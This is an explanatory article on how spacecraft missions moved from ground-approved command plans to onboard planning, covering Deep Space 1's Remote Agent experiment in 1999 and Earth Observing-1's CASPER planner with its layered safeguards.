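# How spacecraft operators moved from approving each plan on the ground to letting spacecraft make their own

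## How plans are made and approved on the ground, and what changes when planning moves on board

In onboard planning, software on a spacecraft chooses and schedules the spacecraft's work during flight. On almost every mission, a team on the ground writes, checks and approves a plan before sending it up. A plan is a set of activities, such as taking an image or driving, with times or an order that fit the spacecraft's power, memory and other limits. Since 1999, a few missions have let an onboard planner generate or revise the plan from goals and current conditions without anyone approving the result first. Deep Space 1, a NASA technology probe, did so for two days. Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite, did so for more than a decade, and the Mars rover Perseverance has done so since October 2023.

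### One plan, from request to telemetry

A scientist's request for an image of one of Saturn's moons from Cassini, the probe that orbited the planet from 2004 to 2017, first had to compete with other requests. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes how planners traditionally trade observations against each other, because deep-space missions are rare, and record the outcome in a mission plan. Cassini's planners worked out the trajectory ten years before the main mission and drafted a command sequence two years before it. A last round of revision began about 20 weeks before execution, according to *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) by Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023).

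A rover team cannot work that far ahead, because tomorrow's drive depends on where the rover stopped today. The team for the Mars rover Curiosity plans campaigns weeks or months in advance but writes the activities for only the next one to three sols (Martian days of about 24 hours 40 minutes). According to Tech Briefs, the turnaround for this kind of rover commanding is 18 hours or less. The European orbiter Mars Express falls in between. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) describes how its science and operations teams start from a three-month plan, work down to one week, and refine that every two days.

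Once the image has a place in the mission plan, schedulers put it on a timeline beside the engineering work. Their tools check the timeline against flight rules, which are written restrictions on commanding the spacecraft. Some rules exist because a single wrong turn of the spacecraft could damage an instrument. On Rosetta, the European comet probe, the Sun had to stay at least 11 degrees from the direction the remote-sensing instruments pointed, or it would damage an ultraviolet spectrometer, according to *Scientific Planning and Commanding of the Rosetta Payload*.

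Engineers then turn the timeline into a sequence, the detailed list of commands that carries it out, such as opening a valve or turning the main antenna to Earth. They often run the sequence on a testbed, a ground copy or simulation of the spacecraft, to predict how the spacecraft will respond, and revise the sequence if the prediction looks wrong. Reviewers then check the result. When they accept it, the plan has prior approval, which means that people have examined this specific plan before the spacecraft executes it.

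NASA's Deep Space Network, a set of large antennas around the world, sends the sequence to the spacecraft in one package, typically of dozens or hundreds of commands. A program on board releases each command at its scheduled time. Afterwards, engineers compare the telemetry (the measurements and event logs the spacecraft sends back) with the earlier prediction. With a fixed sequence, the team knows what should have happened and when, so a match is good evidence that the run was normal.

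### Planner, executive and fault protection

Spacecraft that follow ground-written sequences still make some choices themselves. Many carry an executive, software that turns activities into commands and monitors their progress. They also carry fault protection, independent software that detects dangerous conditions and acts to keep the spacecraft safe. If fault protection can't repair the problem, it aborts the sequence and puts the spacecraft in safe mode, a minimal, stable state that can last for days or weeks while people on the ground work out what to do. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint body of the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry, sets rules for this in *Space segment operability* (2025). The standard requires failure detection to be independent of normal control, for instance by using different sensors, and puts recovery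 from safe mode under ground control.

Neither an executive nor fault protection makes a plan, but Cassini's arrival at Saturn shows how much engineers could do without onboard planning. To enter orbit, the probe had to fire its engine at the right moment, when it was too far away for anyone to step in. If the engine had shut down, the software would have switched to the backup engine, restarted the same sequence and recomputed how much the probe's speed still had to change. Pell and colleagues called Cassini the most autonomous spacecraft design to date. But its engineers had built that response by hand for one event, and the software could not write a new sequence for another.

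A planner works from a spacecraft model, which describes what each activity needs, changes and forbids. For example, one entry might allow the camera to take a picture only while the spacecraft stays pointed at the target. Given a set of goals and the spacecraft's current state, the planner searches for activities and times that satisfy all the entries together.

The times in a plan usually have some slack, which the executive uses to absorb delays. Pell and colleagues, who designed the Remote Agent software for Deep Space 1, give the example of a fuel valve that sticks shut. The executive can open a second feed line instead and let the activity finish late. The plan fails only if the delay runs past the latest end time it allows. The executive then puts the spacecraft in a stable standby state and requests a new plan from the planner.

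### Why missions wanted planning on board

Deep-space missions communicate with Earth at scheduled times. Cassini's designers planned on eight hours of contact once a week outside busy periods. Between scheduled contacts, a spacecraft may broadcast a weak signal, but it gets no confirmation that anyone has received it, so it generally cannot get help quickly. Distance adds to the delay because a radio signal from Saturn takes more than an hour to reach Earth, and the reply takes just as long.

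A spacecraft sometimes has to react faster than its communications allow. Casasco (2026), in *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA*, a survey of guidance, navigation and control work, lists comet flybys, short-lived astronomical events and landings as examples. Large data products cause a related difficulty. If planning a path requires a detailed map and the link is slow, the map may not reach the ground in time.

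The traditional cycle also takes many highly trained people, and when Pell and colleagues began their prototype in 1995, one aim was to minimize the work of ground operators. Running commands at fixed times wastes observing time too. Every command on the Hubble Space Telescope has an exact time at which it must run. Zonak explains in *Event-Driven Operations, OSS and JWST* that if the telescope fails to lock on to a guide star, it loses the whole observation and sits idle until the next one is due to start.

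These are good reasons to put more decisions on board, but not all of them require a planner. Stored commands can operate a spacecraft for a week without contact, and a retry routine got Cassini ready for its engine burn. A planner is worth adding when the right set of activities depends on something operators cannot know in advance, such as what a camera will find or how much energy the battery will hold. Even so, adoption has been slow. Casasco's survey, from May 2026, cites Earth Observing-1 as the existing flight experience with planning for unexpected science events and still rates Europe's technology readiness for onboard mission planning as low.

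### Four things an operator can approve

An operator who stops approving each exact plan can still approve the goals and constraints that go into the planner, the spacecraft model, or the planning software itself.

For example, a team might want its orbiter to take an image of a crater and, if there is power to spare, one of the polar cap during two days out of contact. Traditionally, the team would approve an exact plan, with the crater at 10:00 and the polar cap at 11:30. With an onboard planner, the team would instead approve goals and limits: an image of the crater between 09:00 and 12:00, an image of the polar cap at lower priority, and a battery level that never falls below 40 percent. Engineers would already have approved one tested version of the planning software and a model that specifies how long a turn takes, how much power the camera draws and where the camera must not point.

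During the two days, a heater runs longer than expected and drains the battery, so the planner moves the crater image to 10:40 and drops the polar cap image. No person approves the new plan, but people have already ranked the crater above the polar cap, set the battery limit, specified how long a turn takes, and chosen the software that applies those decisions. The planner cannot add a third target because nobody has given it one.

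If the model in this example allows 10 minutes for a turn that really takes 25, the planner will produce a plan that obeys every rule in the model and fails in space. Cesta and colleagues make this point about planning models generally, and Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, add that a faulty model can lead a planner to unsafe plans as well as useless ones. Under the old procedure, a careful reviewer might have noticed that the time allowed for the turn was too short, but when nobody reads the plan, someone has to find the error in the model beforehand.

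Engineers look for errors in two main ways. They can generate many plans and check each one, which exposes errors but can never prove that none remain. Or they can use a model checker, a program that searches every state the model can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. This can prove that no such state exists, but only in the model. The number of states also tends to grow exponentially with the model's size, so Cesta and colleagues consider the method practical only for models of moderate size.

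Model checkers also raise false alarms. In Shrinah and Eder's example, a checker may report that a model of a microwave oven permits starting the oven with the door open, but a planner whose goal is to heat food would never choose that, since it does not lead to hot food. Designers who try to fix such problems may restrict the model for no benefit. Shrinah and Eder propose checking the model together with a particular goal, but each result then covers only that planning problem. A team therefore cannot fully approve a model without some idea of the goals it will serve.

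The planning software needs its own tests because, even if the model is correct, a bug can make the planner ignore part of it. Engineers usually run the planner on many combinations of goals and starting conditions and check the resulting plans with a separate program.

In the design Pell and colleagues describe, operators can also change the spacecraft's degree of autonomy from day to day by varying how much detail they send. If they send only goals, the planner chooses how to achieve them. If they add a specific activity at a specific time, the planner has to keep it and fill in whatever supporting work it needs. For a risky manoeuvre, operators can go back to writing the commands themselves. A cautious team can begin with very little autonomy and add more as its confidence grows.

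Telemetry is harder to interpret when planning moves on board. Castano and colleagues point out that a small difference in the spacecraft's state can produce a very different plan, and both plans may be normal. Operators therefore have to simulate a range of outcomes before uplink, and afterwards reconstruct which plan the software produced and why. A planner can also hide a fault such as a weakening battery by scheduling around it, so that images keep arriving while the hardware declines. The JPL researchers tested new tools and a new role, the autonomy engineer, in a multi-day exercise built around an imaginary tour of Neptune and its moon Triton. The participating operators could command the spacecraft and interpret its decisions. This result is encouraging for the workflow, but the tools were mock-ups and no spacecraft was flying.

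### The European scale of autonomy

ECSS sorts the execution of routine operations into four levels, which have barely changed since the previous edition, ECSS (2008). The standard doesn't give example missions, so the examples below are based on operators' descriptions of how they command each spacecraft.

| Level | What happens on board | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The ground controls routine operations in real time; the spacecraft stores commands only for safety | XMM-Newton |
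| E2 | The spacecraft executes operations that the ground planned in advance, from stored commands | Hubble |
| E3 | The spacecraft adapts operations to events, using onboard procedures | James Webb Space Telescope |
| E4 | The spacecraft replans its operations to meet goals | Earth Observing-1 |

XMM-Newton, an X-ray observatory, can work at E1 because it is in constant contact with Earth. Controllers upload each command when the spacecraft is due to perform it, according to ESA's *XMM-Newton at 20*. Hubble's time-stamped commands are clearly E2, and Perseverance also followed fixed-time sequences before it began using its planner.

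At E3, the plan is still made on the ground, though this level is easy to mistake for onboard planning. The Webb telescope, for example, receives a list of observations, called visits, each with an execution window during which it is allowed to start. *The JWST Observation Plan Executive* (Zak and Crawford, 2025) describes how the onboard software handles the list. The software waits if a visit's window has not opened and skips the visit if the window has closed. It also skips a visit when the telescope cannot find its guide star, and it stops using a failed instrument until operators resolve the problem. About once a week, operators send up roughly ten days' worth of new visits. The software can therefore determine whether and when an observation takes place, but people choose all the observations and their order.

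At E4, the software makes the plan itself. On Earth Observing-1, programs on board searched new images for events such as eruptions and floods, and a planner then scheduled the response. E4 is a broad level, covering both a planner that is allowed to rearrange a few images and one that runs a whole spacecraft. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) proposes six levels instead, modeled on the scales for cars and aircraft. The ECSS levels classify what happens on board, not how much the software has been tested or which of its inputs people approve.

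At every level of autonomy, the standard requires that the ground be able to switch each autonomous function on and off individually. In normal operation, a function the ground has switched off must stay off until the ground restores it. The spacecraft also needs a way to avoid or resolve conflicts between its own actions and commands the ground has scheduled.

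## Deep Space 1: two days of onboard planning in 1999

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies, including a solar-powered ion engine, a navigation system that worked out the probe's position from pictures of asteroids, and the Remote Agent, software that could plan the probe's work and carry out the plan. On 17 May 1999, according to JPL, artificial intelligence software was in primary command of a spacecraft for the first time. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reported that the Remote Agent ran for 29 hours, stopped because of a software fault, and ran for another six hours that Friday. The planner worked in both runs, and the faults that appeared in flight were in the software around it.

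### How a plan passed through the Remote Agent

The Remote Agent had three main components: a planner, an executive and a diagnosis program named Livingstone. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) traces one goal through all three. The goal was to spend an hour a day on navigation, and operators did not specify how.

A small program, the Mission Manager, stored the goals for the whole experiment and gave the planner those for the next stretch of time. The planner's model specified that navigation required pictures of asteroids, so the planner requested suitable targets from the navigation software and scheduled the pictures. It also added a turn if the camera would otherwise face away from an asteroid. The model also specified that thrusting with the ion engine required 2,416 watts and a constant direction, and that the engine had to be on standby immediately before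 and after.

The planner built a plan step by step and, when it reached a dead end, went back to its most recent choice and tried another. A finished plan had 15 to 25 activities linked by 90 to 134 constraints. Producing one took 50 to 90 minutes on the probe's 20-megahertz processor, which the planner shared with other tasks. That was far too slow to respond to an emergency, so the planner worked either ahead of time, while the previous plan was still running, or with the probe waiting in standby.

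The executive broke each activity in the plan into commands and sent them one at a time to the ordinary flight software. For the asteroid pictures, it commanded a series of exposures and kept checking that the camera was on.

Livingstone received a copy of every command and used its own model to predict what the sensors should show. If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely failure that would explain them. For example, if a sensor showed the camera off just after a command to turn it on, either the switch or the sensor might have failed. Livingstone then recommended a repair, such as repeating the command, and the executive carried it out. If no repair worked, the executive requested a new plan that did not use the failed device.

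### From flight software to a six-day experiment

The Remote Agent started with a much larger role. In 1995, a prototype handled a simulated version of Cassini's arrival at Saturn, and that December its developers joined the team writing Deep Space 1's flight software. In March 1997, the project rebuilt that software on code from Mars Pathfinder, another NASA mission. The Remote Agent became an experiment that would run for at most six days during a quiet part of the cruise.

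As an experiment, the Remote Agent did not have to be ready for launch. Only the small manager program that carried messages between it and the rest of the software had to be on board from the start. The developers also had to keep their contact with the flight team to a minimum. This protected the mission from delays in the experiment, but it meant that the developers did not run the Remote Agent with the real flight software until November 1998, a month after launch. They needed more than another month to get it to produce and execute a plan with that software. Development cost $8 million in all, $3 million of it after the change of role.

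The developers planned to begin with a 12-hour run they called a confidence builder. The executive would carry out a plan made on the ground, with the ion engine off. It would take asteroid pictures, handle one simulated sensor failure and flip a switch on command. If that went well, the planner would take over for six days, with the engine thrusting for about four of them.

Starting small and adding more later was part of an approach that Pell and colleagues had called incremental autonomy in 1998. Engineers first deliver a system with little high-level knowledge, then add more in stages, using what they learn from operating it. Over the same period, operators gradually delegate more to it.

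Variable autonomy meant that operators could change how much they delegated, by mission phase or by activity. They might let the software run a ten-year cruise to Pluto and then plan the one-day flyby themselves, or have the software plan navigation while people scheduled the instruments. The aim was to "minimize the necessity, but maximize the capability, for human interaction", so full autonomy was an option rather than the goal. The software could also reduce its own autonomy. If it couldn't find a plan, or if its plans failed repeatedly, it would stop planning and wait for help.

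In March 1999, two months before the flight, the project examined the six-day plan and added two limits. The Remote Agent was not to switch the camera off after each use, because of concerns about thermal effects, and it could thrust for no more than 12 hours, so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The six-day plan would have switched the camera off three times. The developers compressed the plan into two days and met the camera limit by using a simulated fault already in their scenario, in which the camera's power switch was stuck on. They left the fault active for the whole run, so the Remote Agent could never turn the camera off.

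On 6 May, the probe had an anomaly and went into safe mode. The flight team took about a week to recover it. The project had set aside three weeks for the experiment, but now took back the third to prepare for the asteroid. With one week left, it agreed to skip the 12-hour run and go straight to onboard planning. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, call this strong evidence that the project had gained confidence in the software during testing. The project probably had gained confidence, but it was also short of time, and the two-day run was more valuable than the 12-hour one.

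### What protected the spacecraft

The project's most important safeguard was a single command, sent from the ground or by fault protection, that would make the manager program cut off all messages from the Remote Agent and then stop the software. Nayak and colleagues write that this tight control was important in convincing the project that controllers could easily take the spacecraft back.

With that switch in place, the developers identified only two ways the Remote Agent could endanger the probe. It could use too much memory, processor time or downlink capacity, or it could issue a bad command. They tested the first danger by running a script designed to use up those resources. For the second, they rehearsed the expected scenario under conditions as close to flight as possible. Subsystem engineers then reviewed records of what the software had done, and a program checked its commands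 against the flight rules.

That review was much like the traditional one, except that the engineers were reading plans from rehearsals. The plan the spacecraft would follow in flight did not exist yet, and when the onboard planner finished it, the executive could start carrying it out without waiting for anyone's approval.

Fault protection stayed active throughout. The developers set the Remote Agent to respond to problems slightly sooner than fault protection did, so it had the first chance to fix them. If the Remote Agent took too long, fault protection would terminate it and deal with the problem.

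The Remote Agent also controlled only part of the spacecraft: the camera, the ion engine, navigation, pointing and some power switches. Its model allowed only turns that kept the solar panels facing the Sun. The goals further limited it to pointing the spacecraft's antenna at Earth, its camera at an asteroid or its engine in the thrust direction. Livingstone's model also covered some equipment outside the experiment, so that Livingstone could request an abort if something went wrong there.

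The flight team was less comfortable with the planner than with the other two components, so the developers ran an identical planner on the ground. It used live telemetry from the probe, and a testbed supplied the same navigation software and estimates of how long turns would take. The developers also produced a file of the actions and commands they expected, so that the right specialists could be at their consoles. The ground planner and the file helped people follow the flight, but did not give them a plan to approve.

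Finally, the operations team held two dress rehearsals. The first covered the procedures for starting the Remote Agent and the second ran through the whole two-day scenario.

### Choosing what to test

The Remote Agent could meet far more situations than anyone could test. Its developers started from the scenario they expected to fly and varied the goals, the timing of faults and the responses of the flight software. The Earth Observing-1 team later chose its tests the same way. The Remote Agent developers ran most of the variations on fast, simple simulators because the realistic testbeds were slow and in heavy demand. On the Hotbench, one of the realistic testbeds, they could run only ten tests in four weeks.

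| Testbed | Equipment | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | Ordinary computers and the developers' own simulators | 269, for the planner only, repeated for six releases |
| Babybed | A faster relative of the flight processor and the developers' own simulators | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| Papabed | A flight processor and the project's simulators | 10, run once |
| Hotbench | A flight processor and spare flight hardware | 10, repeated for two releases |
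| Deep Space 1 testbed | A flight processor and spare flight hardware | 2, on the final release |

These are Bernard and colleagues' totals for six months of work by four half-time engineers. They argued for relying on the simple simulators because the Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of messages with the flight software on every testbed, and only the realism of the replies improved. This argument is good for the decisions the software will make but weaker for errors that depend on exact timing, since timing differs between computers.

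From January 1999, a board of senior developers reviewed each proposed software change line by line and decided whether to approve it. Closer to the flight, the project set up its own board as well. The developers' board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Any fix would alter software that had already passed several rounds of testing, and there was less and less time to repeat them. The board often preferred to keep a known bug and restrict the scenario so that the bug would not occur.

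The planner caused particular trouble in these last months because developers kept finding cases in which it worked correctly but could not finish a plan in the time allowed. Formal testing had missed these cases partly because it assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, when some took more than an hour. Compressing six days into two had also removed the gaps between activities, so the planner had to backtrack much more. The tests covered every pair of parameter values, but one failure depended on three values together: how long the engine took to start, how soon the next picture session began and how long the turn to the first asteroid took.

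If the planner ran out of time, it could leave the spacecraft in standby without a plan, but it would not send a dangerous one. This was most likely to happen after a fault, when the spacecraft would need a new plan.

It was too late to redo the whole test program, so the developers redesigned the two-day scenario to avoid the known conflicts and then concentrated on one variable, when the planner might have to start again. This could happen at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. Most neighboring seconds led to plans with the same structure, so the developers used their knowledge of the model to find 25 times at which the structure changed. They then ran 88 tests at, near and between those times.

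The 88 tests exposed two new bugs. The developers estimated from the results that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of possible start times, and they wrote a procedure for continuing the experiment if that happened. The estimate assumes they found all the important boundaries, which they looked for by hand.

### The flight

At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May, telemetry confirmed that the Remote Agent had started. The probe was nearly 120 million kilometers from Earth. The planner began searching for its first plan, and the developers followed the search on a graph.

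They soon saw that the planner was backtracking much more than it had in a rehearsal the day before, when it moved fairly directly to a solution under what they believed were the same conditions. It still produced a correct plan. The developers later traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets that was not the same on the probe as on the testbed, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

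Bernard and colleagues count this as an unplanned success because the planner handled a last-minute change in its goals. But the ground copy of the same software failed, giving a misleading forecast because one of its input files was wrong.

The run then went smoothly for most of a day. The simulated fault prevented the executive from turning off the camera, so the planner made a new plan with the camera left on. The probe turned to its asteroids, took pictures while out of contact with Earth and started its ion engine.

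At about seven on Tuesday morning, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not stopped the engine on schedule. The plan had stopped advancing, although the spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger. The executive could accept individual commands from the ground, so the team used them to collect more information and then ended the run. The team estimated that it had met 70 percent of its objectives.

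By late afternoon, the developers had found the cause. Two parts of the executive exchanged signals. When the first part checked and found no new signal, it paused until the next one arrived. In flight, a signal arrived in the brief gap between the check and the pause. The first part missed it and paused, while the second waited for a reply, so neither could continue.

Programmers call this kind of error a race condition because the result depends on which of two events happens first. They call the resulting standstill a deadlock. The usual remedy is to put the check and the sleep together in a critical section, code that other parts of the program cannot interrupt, but the developers had left it out. According to JPL, the developers had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the error.

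The error was in the executive, the code that executes plans, so it could also have stopped a plan made on the ground. The canceled 12-hour run would have used the executive, but after thousands of runs without the error, there is little reason to think one more would have exposed it.

JPL's announcement credited the Remote Agent with supplying the clues to its own bug. According to Bernard and colleagues' more detailed account, the engineers diagnosed the bug, helped by telemetry that recorded every message between the components. They could see that the software was still running, that it had not aborted the plan and that the problem was bigger than one lost command.

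The developers quickly wrote a patch. In about ten hours overnight, they also designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives and tested it with the patch. On Wednesday, the project accepted the scenario but rejected the patch, which had not been tested enough.

This choice meant flying software with a known fault, but the fault was very rare and had done no damage, and the new run would be short. A patch would have changed the tested program itself, whereas a new scenario only gave it different goals and simulated failures. The change board had been reasoning this way for months. The developers prepared a procedure that would save most of the objectives if the deadlock came back.

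It did not come back on Friday, but as the ion engine was starting, a message about the engine's state was lost somewhere between the flight software and the manager program. The Remote Agent stopped the startup sequence, which Nayak and colleagues consider the correct response to the missing confirmation. But from then on, its record of the engine's state was wrong.

The mismatch turned out to be harmless. When Bernard and colleagues wrote their report, nobody had found the cause of the lost message. They had known that the Remote Agent was vulnerable to such losses. Resending each reading at intervals would have solved the problem, but they had considered that beyond the scope of an experiment.

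The rest of the run went as planned. In response to simulated failures, the software restarted an electronics unit that appeared to have failed, correctly blamed a false reading on a sensor rather than the device it monitored, and switched to a different set of thrusters when one appeared to be stuck off. The team reported that it had met 100 percent of its objectives, most of which were capabilities to demonstrate, such as making a plan on board or replanning after a failure. The result is therefore good evidence that the approach could work on a real spacecraft, but 35 hours of operation is only weak evidence of how reliably it would do so.

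On the ground, the planner accounted for 233 of the project's 580 problem reports and the executive for 100. Nearly half of the reports on the planner concerned its model of the spacecraft, and fewer than a tenth concerned its basic search software. Bernard and colleagues had aimed their tests mainly at the models and expected those tests to cover the underlying programs too, but the deadlock was in one of those programs.

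### Formal verification before and after the flight

Two years earlier, in April and May 1997, another group at NASA's Ames Research Center had found almost the same error by using a model checker on part of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) describes how the group reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with a limited number of tasks.

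The executive runs many tasks at once, and they can conflict, for example if one needs the camera on and another needs it off. Each task therefore locks the settings it depends on. The group checked two rules: a task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked setting changes unexpectedly, every task that relies on it must stop.

The model checker found five errors. One broke the first rule, three broke the second, and the fifth only wasted time by running some code twice. The four serious errors appeared only when tasks interrupted each other at particular moments, and the developers acknowledged that testing would probably have missed them. Building the model took 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one week.

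One of these errors was in a program that watched for unexpected changes. It checked for new events and went to sleep if it found none, so it missed any event that arrived between the check and the sleep. The group recommended putting both steps in a critical section, so that nothing could interrupt them. In 1999, the same mistake in another part of the executive stopped the experiment in flight.

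The group had not checked that other part because its purpose in 1997 was to evaluate model checking, and it had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole Remote Agent. The programmers also wrote the faulty code after the check was over, so even a more thorough check could not have covered it.

After the deadlock, the group wanted to know whether its methods could have found the bug. On Friday 21 May, the developers gave it the source code without revealing where the error was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. They passed these to colleagues, who built a simplified model without being told the exact place the readers suspected. By Sunday morning, the model checker had shown that this model could deadlock in the same way the software had in flight.

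The search was fast, but people did much of it. Members of both teams recognized the pattern from 1997, which helped greatly to narrow down where to look, and the model checker then confirmed their suspicion. In both studies, the group also simplified the code informally, without proving that every error in the original would also appear in the model. They could confirm any error the checker found in the real code, but finding no errors would have been much weaker evidence that the code was safe.

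Bernard and colleagues concluded that engineers should apply formal methods to the parts of such software that stay the same from mission to mission, including the executive's core. The work is expensive, but several missions can share the cost. The spacecraft model, which differs for each mission, was one of the team's biggest challenges. Even a small change to it could have effects elsewhere, because engineers had sometimes built different parts of the model on conflicting assumptions.

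### How much predictability operators could expect

Bernard and colleagues argue that the Remote Agent was predictable in the same sense as fault protection. Nobody knows in advance exactly what fault protection will do on a given day, but engineers test it until they trust it to stay within certain bounds. Bernard and colleagues still found this standard hard to apply themselves. They worried when the planner's search looked unfamiliar on the first day, and later admitted that their discomfort was a "surprising mirror" of the objections they had heard from critics of autonomy.

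They concluded that people can learn to stop expecting complete predictability from an autonomous system, though they find it difficult. In their view, confidence should come from testing the separate pieces of behavior that make up a plan. The planner had never received that particular set of asteroid pictures, but tests had covered how it planned each individual picture.

This is reasonable when the pieces don't affect each other much. The planner's late failures came from pieces that did affect each other. One occurred only when three particular values were combined, so tests of every pair missed it. Bernard and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their report that they had no method for predicting how the Remote Agent would behave in a new situation, so they could not specify exactly where its correct behavior ended. The project could accept this uncertainty for a few days of quiet cruise,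 with narrow goals and a command ready to shut the software down.

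## Earth Observing-1: safeguards and flight tests, 2003 to 2004

NASA launched Earth Observing-1 in November 2000 to test new instruments for imaging land, and began testing an onboard planner on it more than two years later. By 2004, the satellite had made more than 5,000 observations against a goal of 1,000. JPL's developers had designed their software, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, for TechSat-21, a canceled Air Force mission. They had to adapt it to a working satellite whose mission had cost more than $100 million.

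On Deep Space 1, people wrote all the planner's goals before the run, but Earth Observing-1's software could also add goals after examining pictures the satellite had just taken.

### One observation of a volcano

Mount Erebus in Antarctica has a lava lake at its summit. NASA JPL's *New Software on NASA Spacecraft Monitors Active Volcano* describes how the software detected heat from the lake in one image and then ordered more images. The test log in NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* lists two successful tests on Erebus, on 7 and 14 May 2004. In the second, the satellite imaged the volcano at night and followed up with a daytime image.

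An observation of this kind began with goals sent from the ground: the target, some instrument settings and the detection program to run afterwards. The planner, CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning), scheduled the image and the supporting work, such as turning the satellite, preparing the instrument and turning back toward Earth. One observation could involve more than 78 activities.

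CASPER passed these activities to the executive, SCL (Spacecraft Command Language). SCL expanded them into individual commands and sent them to the flight software that had run the satellite since launch. CASPER took tens of minutes to make or change a plan, whereas SCL could respond to a problem within seconds.

The image came from Hyperion, an instrument that measures each spot on the ground in 220 narrow bands of visible and infrared light. The onboard processor could handle only 12 of those bands, so the software copied 12 from the data recorder into memory. The detection program then looked for pixels with the infrared signature of hot rock. Volcanic activity typically fills 5 to 30 pixels in an image of 256 by 1,024 pixels.

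When the program found enough heat, it sent CASPER the goal of taking another image of the volcano. CASPER fitted the image into the plan, which SCL then carried out. According to NASA JPL, this cut the time to react to an event from several days to several hours. Under the usual procedure, the science team chose targets 7 to 14 days before the satellite flew over them.

### How CASPER repaired a plan

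CASPER started with a plan that might break some of the rules in its model and fixed the violations, which its developers called conflicts, one at a time. This method is called iterative repair. Tran, Chien and colleagues, in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*, give an example in which new observations would overfill the data recorder:

1. CASPER adds the new observations to the plan, checks it against the model and finds several conflicts.
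2. It picks one conflict to work on. In this case, the recorder does not have enough free memory.
3. It considers the available kinds of repair: adding an activity that frees memory, removing an observation or moving one. It chooses to move one.
4. It selects an observation and finds a start time at which the recorder will have room.
5. It moves the observation, checks the plan again and repeats the process until no conflicts remain.

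CASPER checks the plan again after each repair because a repair can cause a new conflict. For example, a moved observation might overlap with another activity, and together they might need more power than the satellite has available. CASPER might then move the observation again or delete one of the two activities, so it could produce a safe plan by giving up some of the science.

To save memory on Earth Observing-1, the developers removed the parts of CASPER that could compare plans and look for a better one. CASPER therefore searched only for a plan that broke no rules.

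Memory also limited how far ahead CASPER could plan. A normal week included about 100 observations and 50 ground contacts. The observations alone came to roughly 7,800 activities, and planning them all in detail would have taken about 224 megabytes, but CASPER had only 32. The developers chose to plan the week in outline and fill in the details only for the near future. They were still working on this during the first flight tests, which needed only one or two images at a time.

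### Layers of protection

The first safeguard was CASPER's model, which contained the satellite's operating constraints. But the model or the planner could be wrong, and conditions could change after CASPER finished the plan.

SCL therefore rechecked many of the same constraints against current readings from the satellite just before sending each command. For instance, it confirmed that the radio was in the right mode and the battery held enough energy. If a check failed, SCL withheld the command.

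The satellite's original flight software ran below SCL and had its own fault protection. It treated commands from SCL and from the ground the same way. If a command would have pointed the instruments at the Sun, fault protection would have aborted the turn. Cichy, Chien and colleagues warn in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (2004) that fault protection was not foolproof, so the team did not want to rely on it to catch the planner's mistakes.

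The fourth protection was to run the experiment on a separate processor. Earth Observing-1 had two processors of the same type, one running the satellite and one inside its data recorder. The team put the experiment on the recorder's processor so that a crash would leave the main computer running. This did not protect against harmful commands, because SCL still sent its commands to the main computer.

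All those commands passed through a single program called the bridge. Operators could use it to cut the experiment off from the satellite, much as a single command could shut down the Remote Agent on Deep Space 1.

The layers were not fully independent, because the team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. These checks were consistent with the model and caught changes in the satellite's condition, but any error in the model would carry over into them. In one example, Cichy and colleagues write in their text and code comments that Hyperion's cover must be open for a calibration, but the model and the check generated from it both require the cover to be closed. The mistake may only be in the description, but if the model had been wrong, the check would not have caught the error.

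The rest of SCL's model was separate from CASPER's, so the team had to keep two descriptions of the satellite correct. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues acknowledge in *The EO-1 Autonomous Science Agent* that a single model would have been easier to validate.

SCL also could not perform all its checks in time. In the full design, it checked the satellite's state before a command, then confirmed that the command had arrived and, later, that it had taken effect. But the readings reached SCL at varying rates, and taking an image took only about eight seconds, so the team left out several checks for time-critical commands.

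According to NASA JPL's report, without the checks SCL could no longer ensure that these commands were safe and sent them much as the original flight software would have sent a stored sequence. Execution was no worse than in normal practice, but people would have reviewed a normal sequence beforehand. These commands came from a plan made on board, and only the model and fault protection were left to catch an error.

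### From a hazard to a constraint

In building the model, the developers could draw on a record of how people had already operated the satellite. They started with simple goals such as calibrating an instrument and moved on to observations and downlinks as they gained experience. For each goal, they used operations documents and past command sequences to list the necessary activities and their constraints. They also studied the conditions that triggered fault protection, since a normal plan should never trigger it.

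The developers then gave CASPER old science requests and compared its sequences with the ones the ground team had sent. If two commands came out in a different order, the model might be missing a constraint. They could also replay telemetry from the original observations to see whether the software's predictions matched what the satellite had done. After several rounds of corrections, the results agreed. This method was good at finding errors in familiar operations, but it could not reveal a constraint that no past request had involved.

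Engineers and operators with three years' experience of the satellite then reviewed the models by hand. Finally, specialists in each subsystem studied the commands the experiment could send and listed how those commands might damage the satellite. They proposed safeguards against each hazard in the operating procedures, CASPER, SCL and the flight software. The team added every safeguard it could with reasonable effort.

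One hazard on the list was an instrument overheating because the software had left it on too long. The operations documents set a limit of 19 minutes for Hyperion. In CASPER's model, the developers made this limit a constraint on a larger activity that included both the command to turn the instrument on and the command to turn it off within the allowed time, so CASPER could not schedule one without the other.

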